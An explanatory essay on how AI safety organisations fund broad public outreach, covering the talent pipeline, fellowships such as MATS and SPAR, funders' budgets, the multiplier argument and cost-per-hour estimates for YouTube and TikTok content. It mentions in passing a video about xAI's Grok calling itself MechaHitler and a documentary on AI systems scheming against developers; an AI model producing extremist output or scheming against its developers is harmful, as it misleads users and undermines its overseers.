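# Why AI safety organisations pay for broad public outreach: recruitment, fellowship capacity and the comparison with fundraising

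## What broad outreach and the AI safety talent pipeline are

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether developers lose control of it or people misuse it. Some people in the field are technical researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to check that they do. Others work on policy, security and law.

AI safety is a small field. A few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Organisations that want the field to grow pay for field-building, which is work that increases the number and ability of people working on AI safety. Much of this work is aimed at people who have already shown some interest or aptitude, such as machine-learning students.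 Broad outreach is communication about AI risk for a general audience, through YouTube videos, podcasts, books and advertising. Its funders hope, among other things, that a few of the many people it reaches will end up working in the field. People in the field call the steps between first hearing of AI risk and holding a job in AI safety the talent pipeline.

### One route through the pipeline

Suppose Hannah is a software engineer at an insurance company in Leeds who loosely follows AI news. One evening YouTube recommends a 34-minute video from AI in Context, a channel that 80,000 Hours runs. The video retells AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which rapid AI progress may end in human extinction. Hannah watches it, finds it unsettling, and looks for something to read.

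She finds BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance, and takes one after work. The course teaches her the vocabulary and gives her a rough idea of who works on what, but it does not make her a researcher, so she applies to SPAR, a remote programme that pairs newcomers with a mentor for a research project. That project helps her get into MATS, which brings participants to Berkeley, California, for in-person research and seminars. There she meets people from several research organisations, and one of them later hires her to test new AI models for dangerous behaviour.

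SPAR and MATS are both fellowships, which are selective programmes, usually paid and lasting weeks or months, in which newcomers do supervised AI safety work. The order in which Hannah takes them matters. Roman, who wrote an overview of the whole pipeline on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that someone who applies to MATS with no other experience has little chance, and would send that person to BlueDot or SPAR first. The field once had only a few dozen people. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos (which runs SPAR) and Constellation, that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only around 300 in other kinds of fellowship.

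Few careers progress this smoothly. Roman's overview includes a stage between discovering AI safety and training for it, in which a person starts to consider the work as a possible career. He thinks conferences, retreats and friends are the main influences at this stage. One reader who commented on the overview had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years while working at an unrelated grantmaking foundation. The reader then noticed a job advertisement on LinkedIn, and a college classmate who worked at the organisation encouraged them to apply and sent links to career resources. The application failed, but the reader began exploring the links and eventually completed a BlueDot course. It is hard to say which of these events drew the reader into AI safety, and if they had seen a video during the earlier years, it might have contributed too.

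What follows therefore relies heavily on the idea of a counterfactual recruit, a person who works on AI safety because of an intervention and would not otherwise have done so, or not as soon. If Hannah had been about to sign up for BlueDot anyway, she would not be a counterfactual recruit of the video. If a colleague would have told her about the course two years later, the video gained the field two years of her work, which is valuable but much less than a career.

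80,000 Hours applies this kind of discount to BlueDot, which has taught over 7,000 people. Almost 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would still deserve credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a deliberately modest assumption with no measurement behind it. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' own count of the field. Together they would imply that most people in AI safety are BlueDot alumni, unless the field has grown a great deal since 2025 or the two counts define it differently.

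### Who pays

A large share of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It makes grants mainly on behalf of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook. It has a team for capacity-building, its term for what most others call field-building. Asya Bergal, who works on that team, writes that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's total capacity for making AI grants. Its remit is to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes of any kind, though Bergal says it now focuses mostly on AI.

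That spending is part of a fast-growing budget. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Capacity-building would be roughly two-fifths of the 2025 total if the two figures for 2025 covered the same work, but they probably do not quite match, since Bergal's team also pays for some work outside AI.

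Other funders are smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest for people seeking funding from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists estimates of what the main ones give. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose founding donor is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. These totals cover all kinds of AI safety work. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

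What does the capacity-building money buy? Bergal lists the team's biggest grantees:

- MATS and BlueDot Impact, which train people
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences for people who want to do good effectively
- Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, which give researchers a place to work
- Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI
- 80,000 Hours
- events by FAR.AI, a research organisation, and a number of university groups

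Most of these organisations teach, house or connect people who are already interested in AI safety. Only 80,000 Hours spends heavily on reaching people who are new to the subject. Tarbell reaches the public indirectly, through the newsrooms where its fellows work.

Some of the money goes straight to individuals. Coefficient Giving used to pay people to retrain for AI safety jobs, and in September 2026 it handed that programme to BlueDot. BlueDot's career-transition grants generally range from $20,000 to $200,000, so someone in Hannah's position could leave the insurance company before finding another job.

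The amount that goes to mass communication is harder to establish. The team's standing call for proposals, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, has a category for "resources, media, and communications" that includes books, newsletters, documentaries, YouTube videos and podcasts. Its example projects include a documentary series on whether powerful AI systems might scheme against their developers and a book on what the world might look like before, during and after the arrival of transformative AI. Neither the call nor Bergal gives a figure for the category.

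Judging by a few budgets, mass communication is probably a modest fraction of what funders spend on courses, fellowships, offices and events, but the evidence is too patchy for an estimate. 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024, including about $3 million on marketing. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, made eight grants in 2025 totalling $7.08 million, of which $1 million went to HITRECORD, an online media company. The institute also funds people who make content about AI safety through its Digital Media Accelerator, but does not publish the size of those grants.

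Funders seem to be taking more interest in broad outreach. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff published a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, seeking people to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year. In the discussion below the post, one of them listed "strategic communications" among the areas where new staff would look for gaps and for founders to fill them. Other funders have begun to say what sort of communication they want. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute announced in September 2026 that its accelerator would favour content on the AI industry's "race-to-replace", on escalating harms from advanced systems and on loss of control. The company that administers the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

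### From campuses to YouTube

For most of the field's history, people were recruited mainly through personal contact. Bergal asked several people whose work she rates highly how they had come to do it. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, during his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, joined MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Adam, a younger researcher, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, made most of his close friends there, met a leading researcher at one of its retreats and applied to MATS.

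A 2023 survey shows the same pattern. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk who reached many of his readers through the online forum LessWrong. No video channel appears among the common answers that Bergal reproduces. The survey describes fairly well where the people now in the field came from, but it is weak evidence against video, because it came before the large video projects and many recruits take years to enter the field.

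Rob Miles was explaining AI risk on YouTube years before the present wave of broad outreach, and 80,000 Hours has published a podcast for much of its existence. By its own account, 80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million on social-media advertisements and sponsored segments in other people's YouTube videos between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its newsletter list grew from about 279,000 addresses at the end of 2022 to about 563,000 at the end of 2024. But an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as the organisation wanted. It decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into material that people would watch or read for its own sake, starting with video.

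The video programme that 80,000 Hours launched in 2025 is the clearest sign of the turn to mass audiences. The organisation decided to create it in mid-2024, after some of its earlier videos did well. Chana Messinger took charge of the programme in February 2025, and its channel, AI in Context, opened on 9 July with the AI 2027 video that Hannah watched. That same year, 80,000 Hours narrowed its main focus to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, partly because its staff had come to think it might arrive soon.

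When Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd, the channel's presenter, announced their first subject, they explained that they wanted a story a wide audience would have reason to watch before knowing or trusting them. They thought a video on why AI might threaten human existence would depend more on trust, which a new channel did not have. They still hoped to reach thoughtful people who had been following AI lightly and were not sure what to make of it. Floyd himself came into the field by the older route. A workshop on AI risk in 2022 persuaded him that the problem was serious, and he met Messinger while teaching at a selective programme for young people.

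Since then, field-builders have started to train communicators much as they train researchers. Manifund founder Austin Chen and Akshyae Singh started the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco for people who make content about AI safety. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* describes the original idea as "something like MATS, but for TikTok creators". The first group, from January to March 2026, had 11 fellows (*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*), and the second has 14 (*Meet the fellows*).

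### Recruits, support and donations

Outreach can produce recruits for the field, public or political support for measures against AI risk, and donations. One video can produce some of each, so it is easy to count the same audience more than once or to defend a project by whichever result looks best. 80,000 Hours wanted its video programme to cause career changes, raise the status of relevant ideas and motivate people to act. The first of these aims is recruitment, and the other two have more to do with support. 80,000 Hours did not list fundraising as an aim.

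How much an ordinary viewer matters depends on whether a funder is paying for recruits or political support. Almost all the recruitment value comes from a very small number of people, so someone who enjoys a video, worries briefly and returns to an unrelated job adds almost nothing. That person does matter for political support, because they vote, answer polls and may write to a representative. Roman makes a similar point about people at protests against AI. Many of them may never want a research job, but they could help build political capital for slowdowns or for safety checks on new models, and he wonders whether they need a separate pipeline.

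Some funders already pay for work aimed directly at building support. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a grant for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions while they are politically vulnerable. That grant could succeed without anyone changing jobs. The Future of Life Institute wants videos about a "race-to-replace", which also seem aimed more at public opinion than at recruitment, though they may well recruit people too.

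Other organisations do outreach mainly to persuade people to donate to effective charities. A group of them, which Coefficient Giving supports through a fund for effective giving and careers, moved about $300 million in donations in 2025. The need for small donors is less obvious in AI safety, since Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own impact.

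## The argument for outreach as recruitment

People who pay for recruitment usually defend it with what they call the multiplier argument. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) compares spending a little time doing AI safety work yourself with spending it trying to persuade an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, their career almost doubles what you achieve in your lifetime, in exchange for perhaps a few weeks of your own work.

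### When the multiplier works

Bergal calls this the naive version, because it depends on two conditions. The direct work you give up must not be too valuable, and you must be able to persuade people who are about as good as you are. Both conditions fit into one inequality. Recruiting does more good than direct work when

n × Y × r > t

where t is the time you spend recruiting, in years, n is the number of people who join the field because of you, Y is the number of years of work that each of them adds, and r is the value of a year of their work relative to a year of yours.

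Suppose Daniel, a safety researcher, takes three months off research to organise a retreat for students. One student who was about to join a trading firm goes into AI safety instead, does work as good as Daniel's and stays for ten years. The field gains forty times as much research time as Daniel gave up. Even if the student would have gone into AI safety two years later without him, the retreat added two years of work, eight times what he gave up.

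Suppose that everyone enjoys the retreat but only one student changes plans, and that student would have applied to the same fellowship four months later anyway. If the student is half as productive as Daniel, the retreat has gained the equivalent of two months of Daniel's work and used three. The argument can also fail when the retreat succeeds in persuading students. If Daniel was the only person who could finish a test for dangerous behaviour before a company released its next model, his three months might have been worth fifty times as much as the same time from the student. Then r is 0.02, and ten years of the student's work are worth slightly less than the three months Daniel spent on the retreat.

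Bergal spends most of her post on whether it is feasible to influence people's career choices. She thinks her team's surveys and interviews show that fairly simple interventions reliably change these choices, though one might expect them to be too chaotic to influence on purpose. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told her that at university he was fairly sure he would go into finance. A call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours convinced him that he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers and should just gather information. After graduating he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then did a year of AI safety internships instead.

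Other stories in the post imply a much smaller Y. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that her friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, though a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

There is less evidence on the value of the direct work given up, and Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical safety and grants for capacity-building, and came to think that the capacity-building team was having several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical grantmaking has better opportunities now, but that many of the people larger safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to start capacity-building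 organisations. Her team funds such organisations, so she has seen more of their results than most people, but she also has a reason to favour this conclusion.

She asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, about the claim. He said that people with the ability should strongly consider it, but that he did not know how many people had that ability. He was very unsure whether Redwood had produced more by doing research or MATS had by training researchers, and thought MATS was at least competitive.

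Daniel may be able to combine research with capacity-building. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Bergal that he would like researchers to spend more of their time on capacity-building, because each helps the other. 80,000 Hours says that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students. But it warns that people find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than to move back, so Daniel could lose more than three months of research if he left it altogether.

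A funder faces the same choice between paying for research and paying for recruits. Hazell (2025), in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, argues that three months of a fellow's salary is a small price for changing the direction of a career. He adds that fellows often go on to train and mentor others. If they do, one recruit leads to another and the multiplier compounds, as long as the later recruits would not have joined anyway.

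### What readers objected to

When Bergal's post appeared on LessWrong, several readers questioned quantities that the simple version assumes. One expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people starting serious work on AI safety in the next year would never become as good at research as the best AI systems. In that case, Y may be a year or two instead of a career. This reader would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment, which include broad outreach.

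Another reader replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it. Newcomers, on this view, can be good at that without years of training. The objector agreed that policy and communications were much less exposed, but still expected that newcomers with too little background would soon have nothing to add to a team of AI agents.

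Bergal thinks most capacity-building is worthwhile even on very short timelines, because she has seen many people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. She makes a partial exception for work with high school students. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, outreach to both high school and college students is much less valuable on 2027 timelines than on 2035 or 2045 ones. It is unclear how typical the fast transitions Bergal describes are. Nanda, for example, discovered LessWrong at 14 and began his internships only after finishing his degree.

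Another objection is that the multiplier argument leaves out what other causes lose when people move to AI safety. One reader had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. A second reader agreed that some people should not switch, but thought that many talented people stay away because they underrate themselves. That reader described how Kairos words its decision emails to suggest other options to some applicants without discouraging those who would read too much into a rejection. Another reader knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk.

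These replies show that some switches go well, but they do not measure the loss from the work each recruit gives up, which should be subtracted from the recruit's value. A funder might consider that loss close to zero for Hannah, the software engineer at an insurance company. For a doctor running a good vaccination programme, it could cancel most of the gain.

Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazell's post, doubted whether a good job in the field is the right thing to count. He was confident that Horizon, which runs policy fellowships, picks talented people and places them well, but not sure they would use their positions to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving replied that he judges such programmes by where the fellows end up and how good they seem to be, but said he could share little evidence on how good they are. This does not really answer Dickens, since able,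 well-placed fellows may still not work on reducing that risk.

One reader on LessWrong thought the multiplier would soon grow. They expected a lot of new money for AI safety, partly from donors at the AI company Anthropic, and argued that good people and projects to fund would then be scarcer than money.

### From one friend to a million strangers

The maker of a video knows almost nothing about the people watching and will never speak to most of them, whereas someone recruiting a friend knows whether the friend is talented and can argue with them for as long as it takes. A funder therefore needs a longer argument to justify broad outreach as recruitment, and that argument has five premises.

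1. Attention is cheap. Broad outreach buys an hour of a stranger's time for far less than a course or a retreat would cost. Mox, a community space in San Francisco, called this "attention arbitrage" when it proposed a fellowship for video creators, and estimated that a dollar buys about two hours of viewing. If attention is expensive, the same money would find more recruits elsewhere.

2. Some of the people reached apply to courses, fellowships or jobs. If nobody does, the funder has to justify the video by the public support it wins.

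3. Programmes and employers can take them. This depends on absorptive capacity, the number of additional suitable people they can accept without lowering their standard. If they have no room, outreach mostly produces rejections, or else displacement, in which a recruit takes a place that another suitable person would have filled. Paying for more mentors or more jobs would then do more good than another video.

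4. They are counterfactual recruits. If they would all have come just as soon anyway, the video has added nothing to the field, however warmly they speak of it afterwards.

5. Their work reduces risk. If the work is useless, the field has grown and nobody is safer. If it does harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, the funder would have done better to fail at an earlier step.

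Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and the degrees multiply. In an invented example, a video costs $200,000 and reaches a million people. If one viewer in 10,000 applies to something, one applicant in ten ends up with a job in the field, and three in ten of those hired would not otherwise have come, the video produces three counterfactual recruits at about $67,000 each. That looks like good value if each of them does ten years of good work. If instead only one viewer in 100,000 applies and only one in ten of those hired would not otherwise have come, the expected number of recruits falls to 0.1 and the cost per recruit rises to $2 million. The view count would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

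The application rate and the counterfactual share also tend to be high for different viewers. Someone who applies to a fellowship after a single video was probably already interested in AI and might well have found the field without it. Viewers who had never thought about the subject are more likely to be counterfactual recruits, but less likely to apply or to be ready for a fellowship. A funder who combines the first group's application rate with the second group's counterfactual share will overestimate what the video achieves.

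### Broad or targeted outreach

The main alternative to broad outreach is to target people who seem likely to be suitable, such as students at strong computer science departments. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning the best people are considerably more productive than their peers. If such people are rare and tend to gather in a few places, addressing everybody is wasteful. Three of the nine people whose stories Bergal published came through the AI safety community at Harvard, which suggests that a small student group in the right place can have a large effect.

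Targeted outreach also allows for personal contact, which seems to matter to people in a way that information alone does not. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that students in the Harvard group made sure to nudge him to apply for things, and that it felt as if they believed in him. Aric Floyd, the presenter of AI in Context, remembered how much the organisers of a 2022 workshop had spent on each attendee, which he took as a sign that they thought it was worth his while, specifically, to think about AI risk. A video can't easily give an individual viewer that impression.

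These stories are weaker evidence for clustering than they look. Bergal says she cherry-picked the people to some extent. Organisers have also put years of work into a few universities, so many recruits would come from those universities even if suitable people were spread much more evenly.

That possibility is the main reason for broad outreach. Hannah has no student group in Leeds and won't be at a retreat for undergraduates. The field may particularly need people at her stage of life, since 80,000 Hours says that AI safety has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers. Bergal would like more written and video content that might reach new audiences, as well as events for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area. Coefficient Giving is willing to fund material on familiar topics if it is for new audiences or more accessible.

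Reaching new people may also require a different style. Martin Percy, who has experience engaging non-technical people on AI, finds much AI safety outreach dry, with text-heavy web pages and complicated YouTube lectures. He thinks talented people in media or government would respond better to something entertaining and interactive that lets them express their own views.

Broad outreach may not reach the right people, though. Trazzi (2025), in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok*, reported that his daily clips had reached more than a million people in two weeks, and argued that most outreach was missing younger people who get their information from TikTok. He named Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, as an example of the sort of person he wanted to reach. Blair replied that she had never used TikTok and had been reading LessWrong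 well before she heard of TikTok. She suspected that many of the most driven people avoid apps like that. Her case is a reasonable warning about TikTok, but it is weak evidence about broad outreach in general, which is meant to find people who have never come across LessWrong.

The two approaches often influence the same person. Nanda found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel by Yudkowsky. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, read the same novel in high school but turned towards AI only years later, because of a university group and a book on existential risk. Bergal speculates that events often make a career change seem like a real possibility to people who had engaged with the ideas online in an abstract or detached way. Trazzi also expects most people to need several exposures before they act.

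This makes credit hard to assign. If Nanda needed both the novel and the call with 80,000 Hours, he would not have joined the field had either been missing. He would then be a counterfactual recruit of each, but a funder who added up the recruits from both would count him twice.

### How good the content has to be

Bergal also thinks the impact of content varies much more than that of programmes and events. In her team's experience, programmes and events can have a sizeable impact without being exceptionally good, so a wide range of people can usefully run them. The most successful books, blogs and videos have been extremely influential, but she thinks most people who produce content should expect it to reach few people.

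The difference makes sense if personal contact is a large part of what leads people to change their plans. Even a mediocre retreat puts thirty students in a house with a few researchers for a weekend, and a conversation there may change somebody's plans. A mediocre video gets a few hundred views, and nobody talks to the viewers afterwards. But a brilliant retreat still reaches only thirty students, while an excellent video can reach millions at almost no extra cost.

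For mass media, this means averages can mislead. Suppose a funder pays for ten videos at $50,000 each. Nine get 20,000 views each and the tenth gets five million. The funder has paid about ten cents a view overall, but each of the nine ordinary videos cost $2.50 a view. The funder can still do well if it pays for enough attempts, or if it can recognise a promising creator early and give that person more money. Someone deciding whether to leave a research job and start a channel gets only one attempt, which will usually have an ordinary result.

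The same inequality makes successful channels a poor guide to what a new one will achieve, because failed channels are much harder to notice. Advertising avoids part of this problem, since anyone can buy views for an ordinary video. But the people who see an advertisement may not be the ones a funder wants to reach, and 80,000 Hours came to suspect this of its own advertising.

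## What an hour of public attention costs and what it is worth

The first premise, that attention is cheap, held up very well for the video Hannah watched. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views, and people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching it. 80,000 Hours paid about $50,000 in direct costs, and its staff put in about 450 hours, which the team valued at roughly another $110,000. An engagement hour, one hour that one person spends watching, reading or listening to outreach, therefore cost about 11 cents.

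In 2024, before it had a video team, 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million and recorded 578,733 engagement hours across all its content, or about $18 per hour. Comparing the video with this figure makes the video look better than it should, because much of the money went on career advice, a job board and other services that produce few or no engagement hours. Still, one video gathered more than twice as many hours in under six months as all the organisation's content had in a year.

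### Two early successes

The team had guessed that the video would get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Views averaged a little over nine minutes, so if the guess had been right, an hour of viewing would have cost between $20 and $68. 80,000 Hours was evidently willing to make the video at an hourly cost no better than its 2024 average, and the actual cost of 11 cents an hour was a surprise.

The channel's second long video came out in October 2025 and told how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, came to call itself MechaHitler. In the post announcing the video, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the team expected direct costs of up to 1.8 times those of the first, mostly because filming is more expensive in the San Francisco Bay Area than in London. Direct costs came to about $64,000, or about $174,000 including staff time. By December the video had 2.7 million views and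 419,000 hours of watch time. The team puts the cost at 39 cents per hour watched, though its rounded totals give 42 cents.

People watched about nine minutes per view of this video too, so nearly all of the difference in price came from the number of views. The team isn't sure why the second video got fewer, but suspects that people were less inclined to share it and that a new channel is less exciting the second time. Hank Green, a very popular YouTuber, told his followers to watch the video twice, but the team saw no clear effect on its views.

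The cost of an hour of attention also depends on when it is calculated. The AI 2027 video had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours reviewed its work in September 2025, which works out at about 20 cents an hour, and it passed 10 million views in 2026. People keep watching a successful video after its makers stop spending money on it, so a comparison between an old channel and a new one partly reflects their ages.

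The published costs probably leave something out. The two videos took 450 hours each, which together is less than half a year of one person's work, but the programme had two staff members for much of 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the end of that year records that the team had doubled to four. Somebody also has to plan, hire and build the channel. The launch of the first video relied on a newsletter with about 500,000 readers, many of whom 80,000 Hours had gained through years of paid marketing. The result would hold even if the two videos had really cost $1 million, because an hour of attention would then have cost about 55 cents.

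It is harder to say whether the next ten videos will do as well. Two successes make it unlikely that the first was pure luck, but both came from one team with one presenter, and an hour of public attention cost more than three times as much with the second video as with the first. A third video, on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed in 2026 and took longer to make than either of the others.

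### How much a video hour is worth

The video team at 80,000 Hours considers it reasonable to value an hour of watching YouTube at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading the organisation's website. Nobody at 80,000 Hours thinks the YouTube hour is worth as much. The team's viewers are much less likely than the site's readers to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and watching is usually more passive than reading. But viewers are less likely to have found 80,000 Hours on their own, which makes an hour of their attention worth more.

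80,000 Hours pays either 3 or 300 times the cost of a video hour for the equivalent of one website hour.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost of a video hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost of a website-equivalent hour, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost of a website-equivalent hour, at 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

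People spent 157,239 hours on the website in 2024. At that rate, the AI 2027 video did as much as the website does in about three years if a video hour is worth a third of a website hour, but only as much as it does in eleven days if a video hour is worth a three-hundredth.

The team argues that even the lowest value leaves the cost towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile for its other programmes. That is more plausible for the first video, at $33 per website-equivalent hour, than for the second, at $117. Using the organisation's average of $18 an hour as a rough standard, the first video meets it if a video hour is worth at least about 1/160 of a website hour, and the second if it is worth at least about 1/46. Both videos meet the standard across most of the range. At 1/30, for example, a website-equivalent hour costs $3.30 from the first video and $11.70 from the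 second.

The range is a guess, since the team has no good data on who is watching. The 80,000 Hours podcast offers a small hint that the discount should be steep. YouTube supplied 64% of the podcast's engagement time in June 2025, up from 20% in 2024, but 80,000 Hours thinks this growth may be less exciting than growth elsewhere because the YouTube audience may be less engaged. Those viewers at least chose to watch long interviews, which shows more interest than clicking on a dramatic video about the end of the world.

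### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

A donor choosing between channels needs a unit that works for all of them. Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), proposed one. Abramovitch recommends grants for Manifund, and he worked on the estimates with Austin Chen. They hoped to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, where donors can open a spreadsheet and see what each charity achieves per dollar. The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

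QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Multiplying the first three terms gives the number of minutes people watched. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube. He assumed the average viewer watches 33% of a video unless the creator sent him better figures. The remaining terms are judgements.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person from the world's population scores 1, and the score rises for people who are influential, unusually able or at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch would give 0 to someone who will die right after the video and perhaps a billion to an audience of only the US president. Real channels should mostly score between 1 and 10.

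Qf is fidelity, which covers how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. The reference for the score is an average video by Robert Miles, the early AI safety YouTuber. If you would trade four minutes of another channel's videos for one minute of his, the other channel scores 0.25.

Qm is alignment, which measures how closely a video's message matches the one the funder most wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a funder most wants viewers to move into AI safety careers and cares half as much about persuading them that AI development should pause. A video calling for a pause then scores 0.5, and one urging everyone to build AI as fast as possible scores −1. Two funders can therefore apply the formula correctly to the same channels and rank them in opposite orders, especially if one is paying for recruits and the other for political support.

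Abramovitch then divides by cost. He counts creators' unpaid time at roughly what they could earn elsewhere, and he subtracts what a channel earns from advertising and sponsors. The subtraction can produce odd results. He estimated that the podcast Cognitive Revolution had cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so he divided its minutes by $250,000. Another $250,000 in revenue would have reduced its net cost to zero and made its score infinite.

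Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's own channel and that it had cost $1 million, at $100,000 a year for about ten years, which gives 31.6 viewer minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave the audience a weight of 12. Fidelity is 1 because Miles is the reference. If alignment is also 1, the channel produces about 379 QAVMs per dollar.

Abramovitch concluded that good AI safety channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours. He compared this with other ways of buying attention. Paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, or about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, also about 8 viewer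 minutes per dollar. He would triple the Super Bowl figure because Americans are richer and more influential than the average person. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video.

The channels do better than the advertisements, but the gap is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The 8 viewer minutes from paid promotion are not adjusted for quality, while that adjustment can account for most of a channel's score. Miles's channel beats paid promotion by about four to one in unweighted minutes, and by 47 to one if only his minutes are weighted. Advertisements probably deserve a lower weight per minute, because the people who see them did not choose to watch, but how much lower is another guess.

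### What the creators disputed

The analysis also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), and several of the creators replied there. The analysis had given Trazzi's TikTok clips a score of 18, but he got 389 using his own figures. He first described both numbers as quality-adjusted, but they appear to be plain viewer minutes per dollar.

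Part of the gap came from an error in the estimated watch time. Trazzi had sent Abramovitch his view counts but not his watch time, and Abramovitch's estimate was about a tenth of the true total. The rest came from a disagreement about cost. Trazzi counted the $8,000 he had received for four weeks on a grant. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks in which Trazzi had been posting, at the $2,000 a week Trazzi had asked for, for a total of $26,000. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. A funder should side with Abramovitch, since a creator who works unpaid at first will probably want a salary later. With the correct watch time and the higher cost, the clips come to 160 viewer minutes per dollar.

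Abramovitch and Trazzi still disagreed about the weights after the data were settled. Abramovitch had given the clips an overall quality of about 0.1 because he thought short clips reach a worse audience and convey little. Trazzi based his own estimate on the age and location of his viewers and the content of his ten most successful clips. He first put fidelity at 0.9, but halved it after another commenter doubted that anything on TikTok could score that high when people scroll so idly. Trazzi did not want his best clips to outrank a good podcast. His overall figure was 1. With Abramovitch's weight, the clips produce 16 QAVMs per dollar, twice the number of unweighted minutes that paid promotion buys. With Trazzi's, they produce 160, which would put them among the good channels.

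Miles thought he had received only about $300,000, and he pointed out that Abramovitch had left out the videos he presented on Computerphile, a larger channel about computer science. Counting those, Miles estimated that people had watched between 121 and 144 million minutes of his work, and that the analysis had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. Even at that cost, the additional minutes would raise his score from about 379 to at least 1,450. But neither cost estimate includes what Computerphile spent on making the videos and building its audience.

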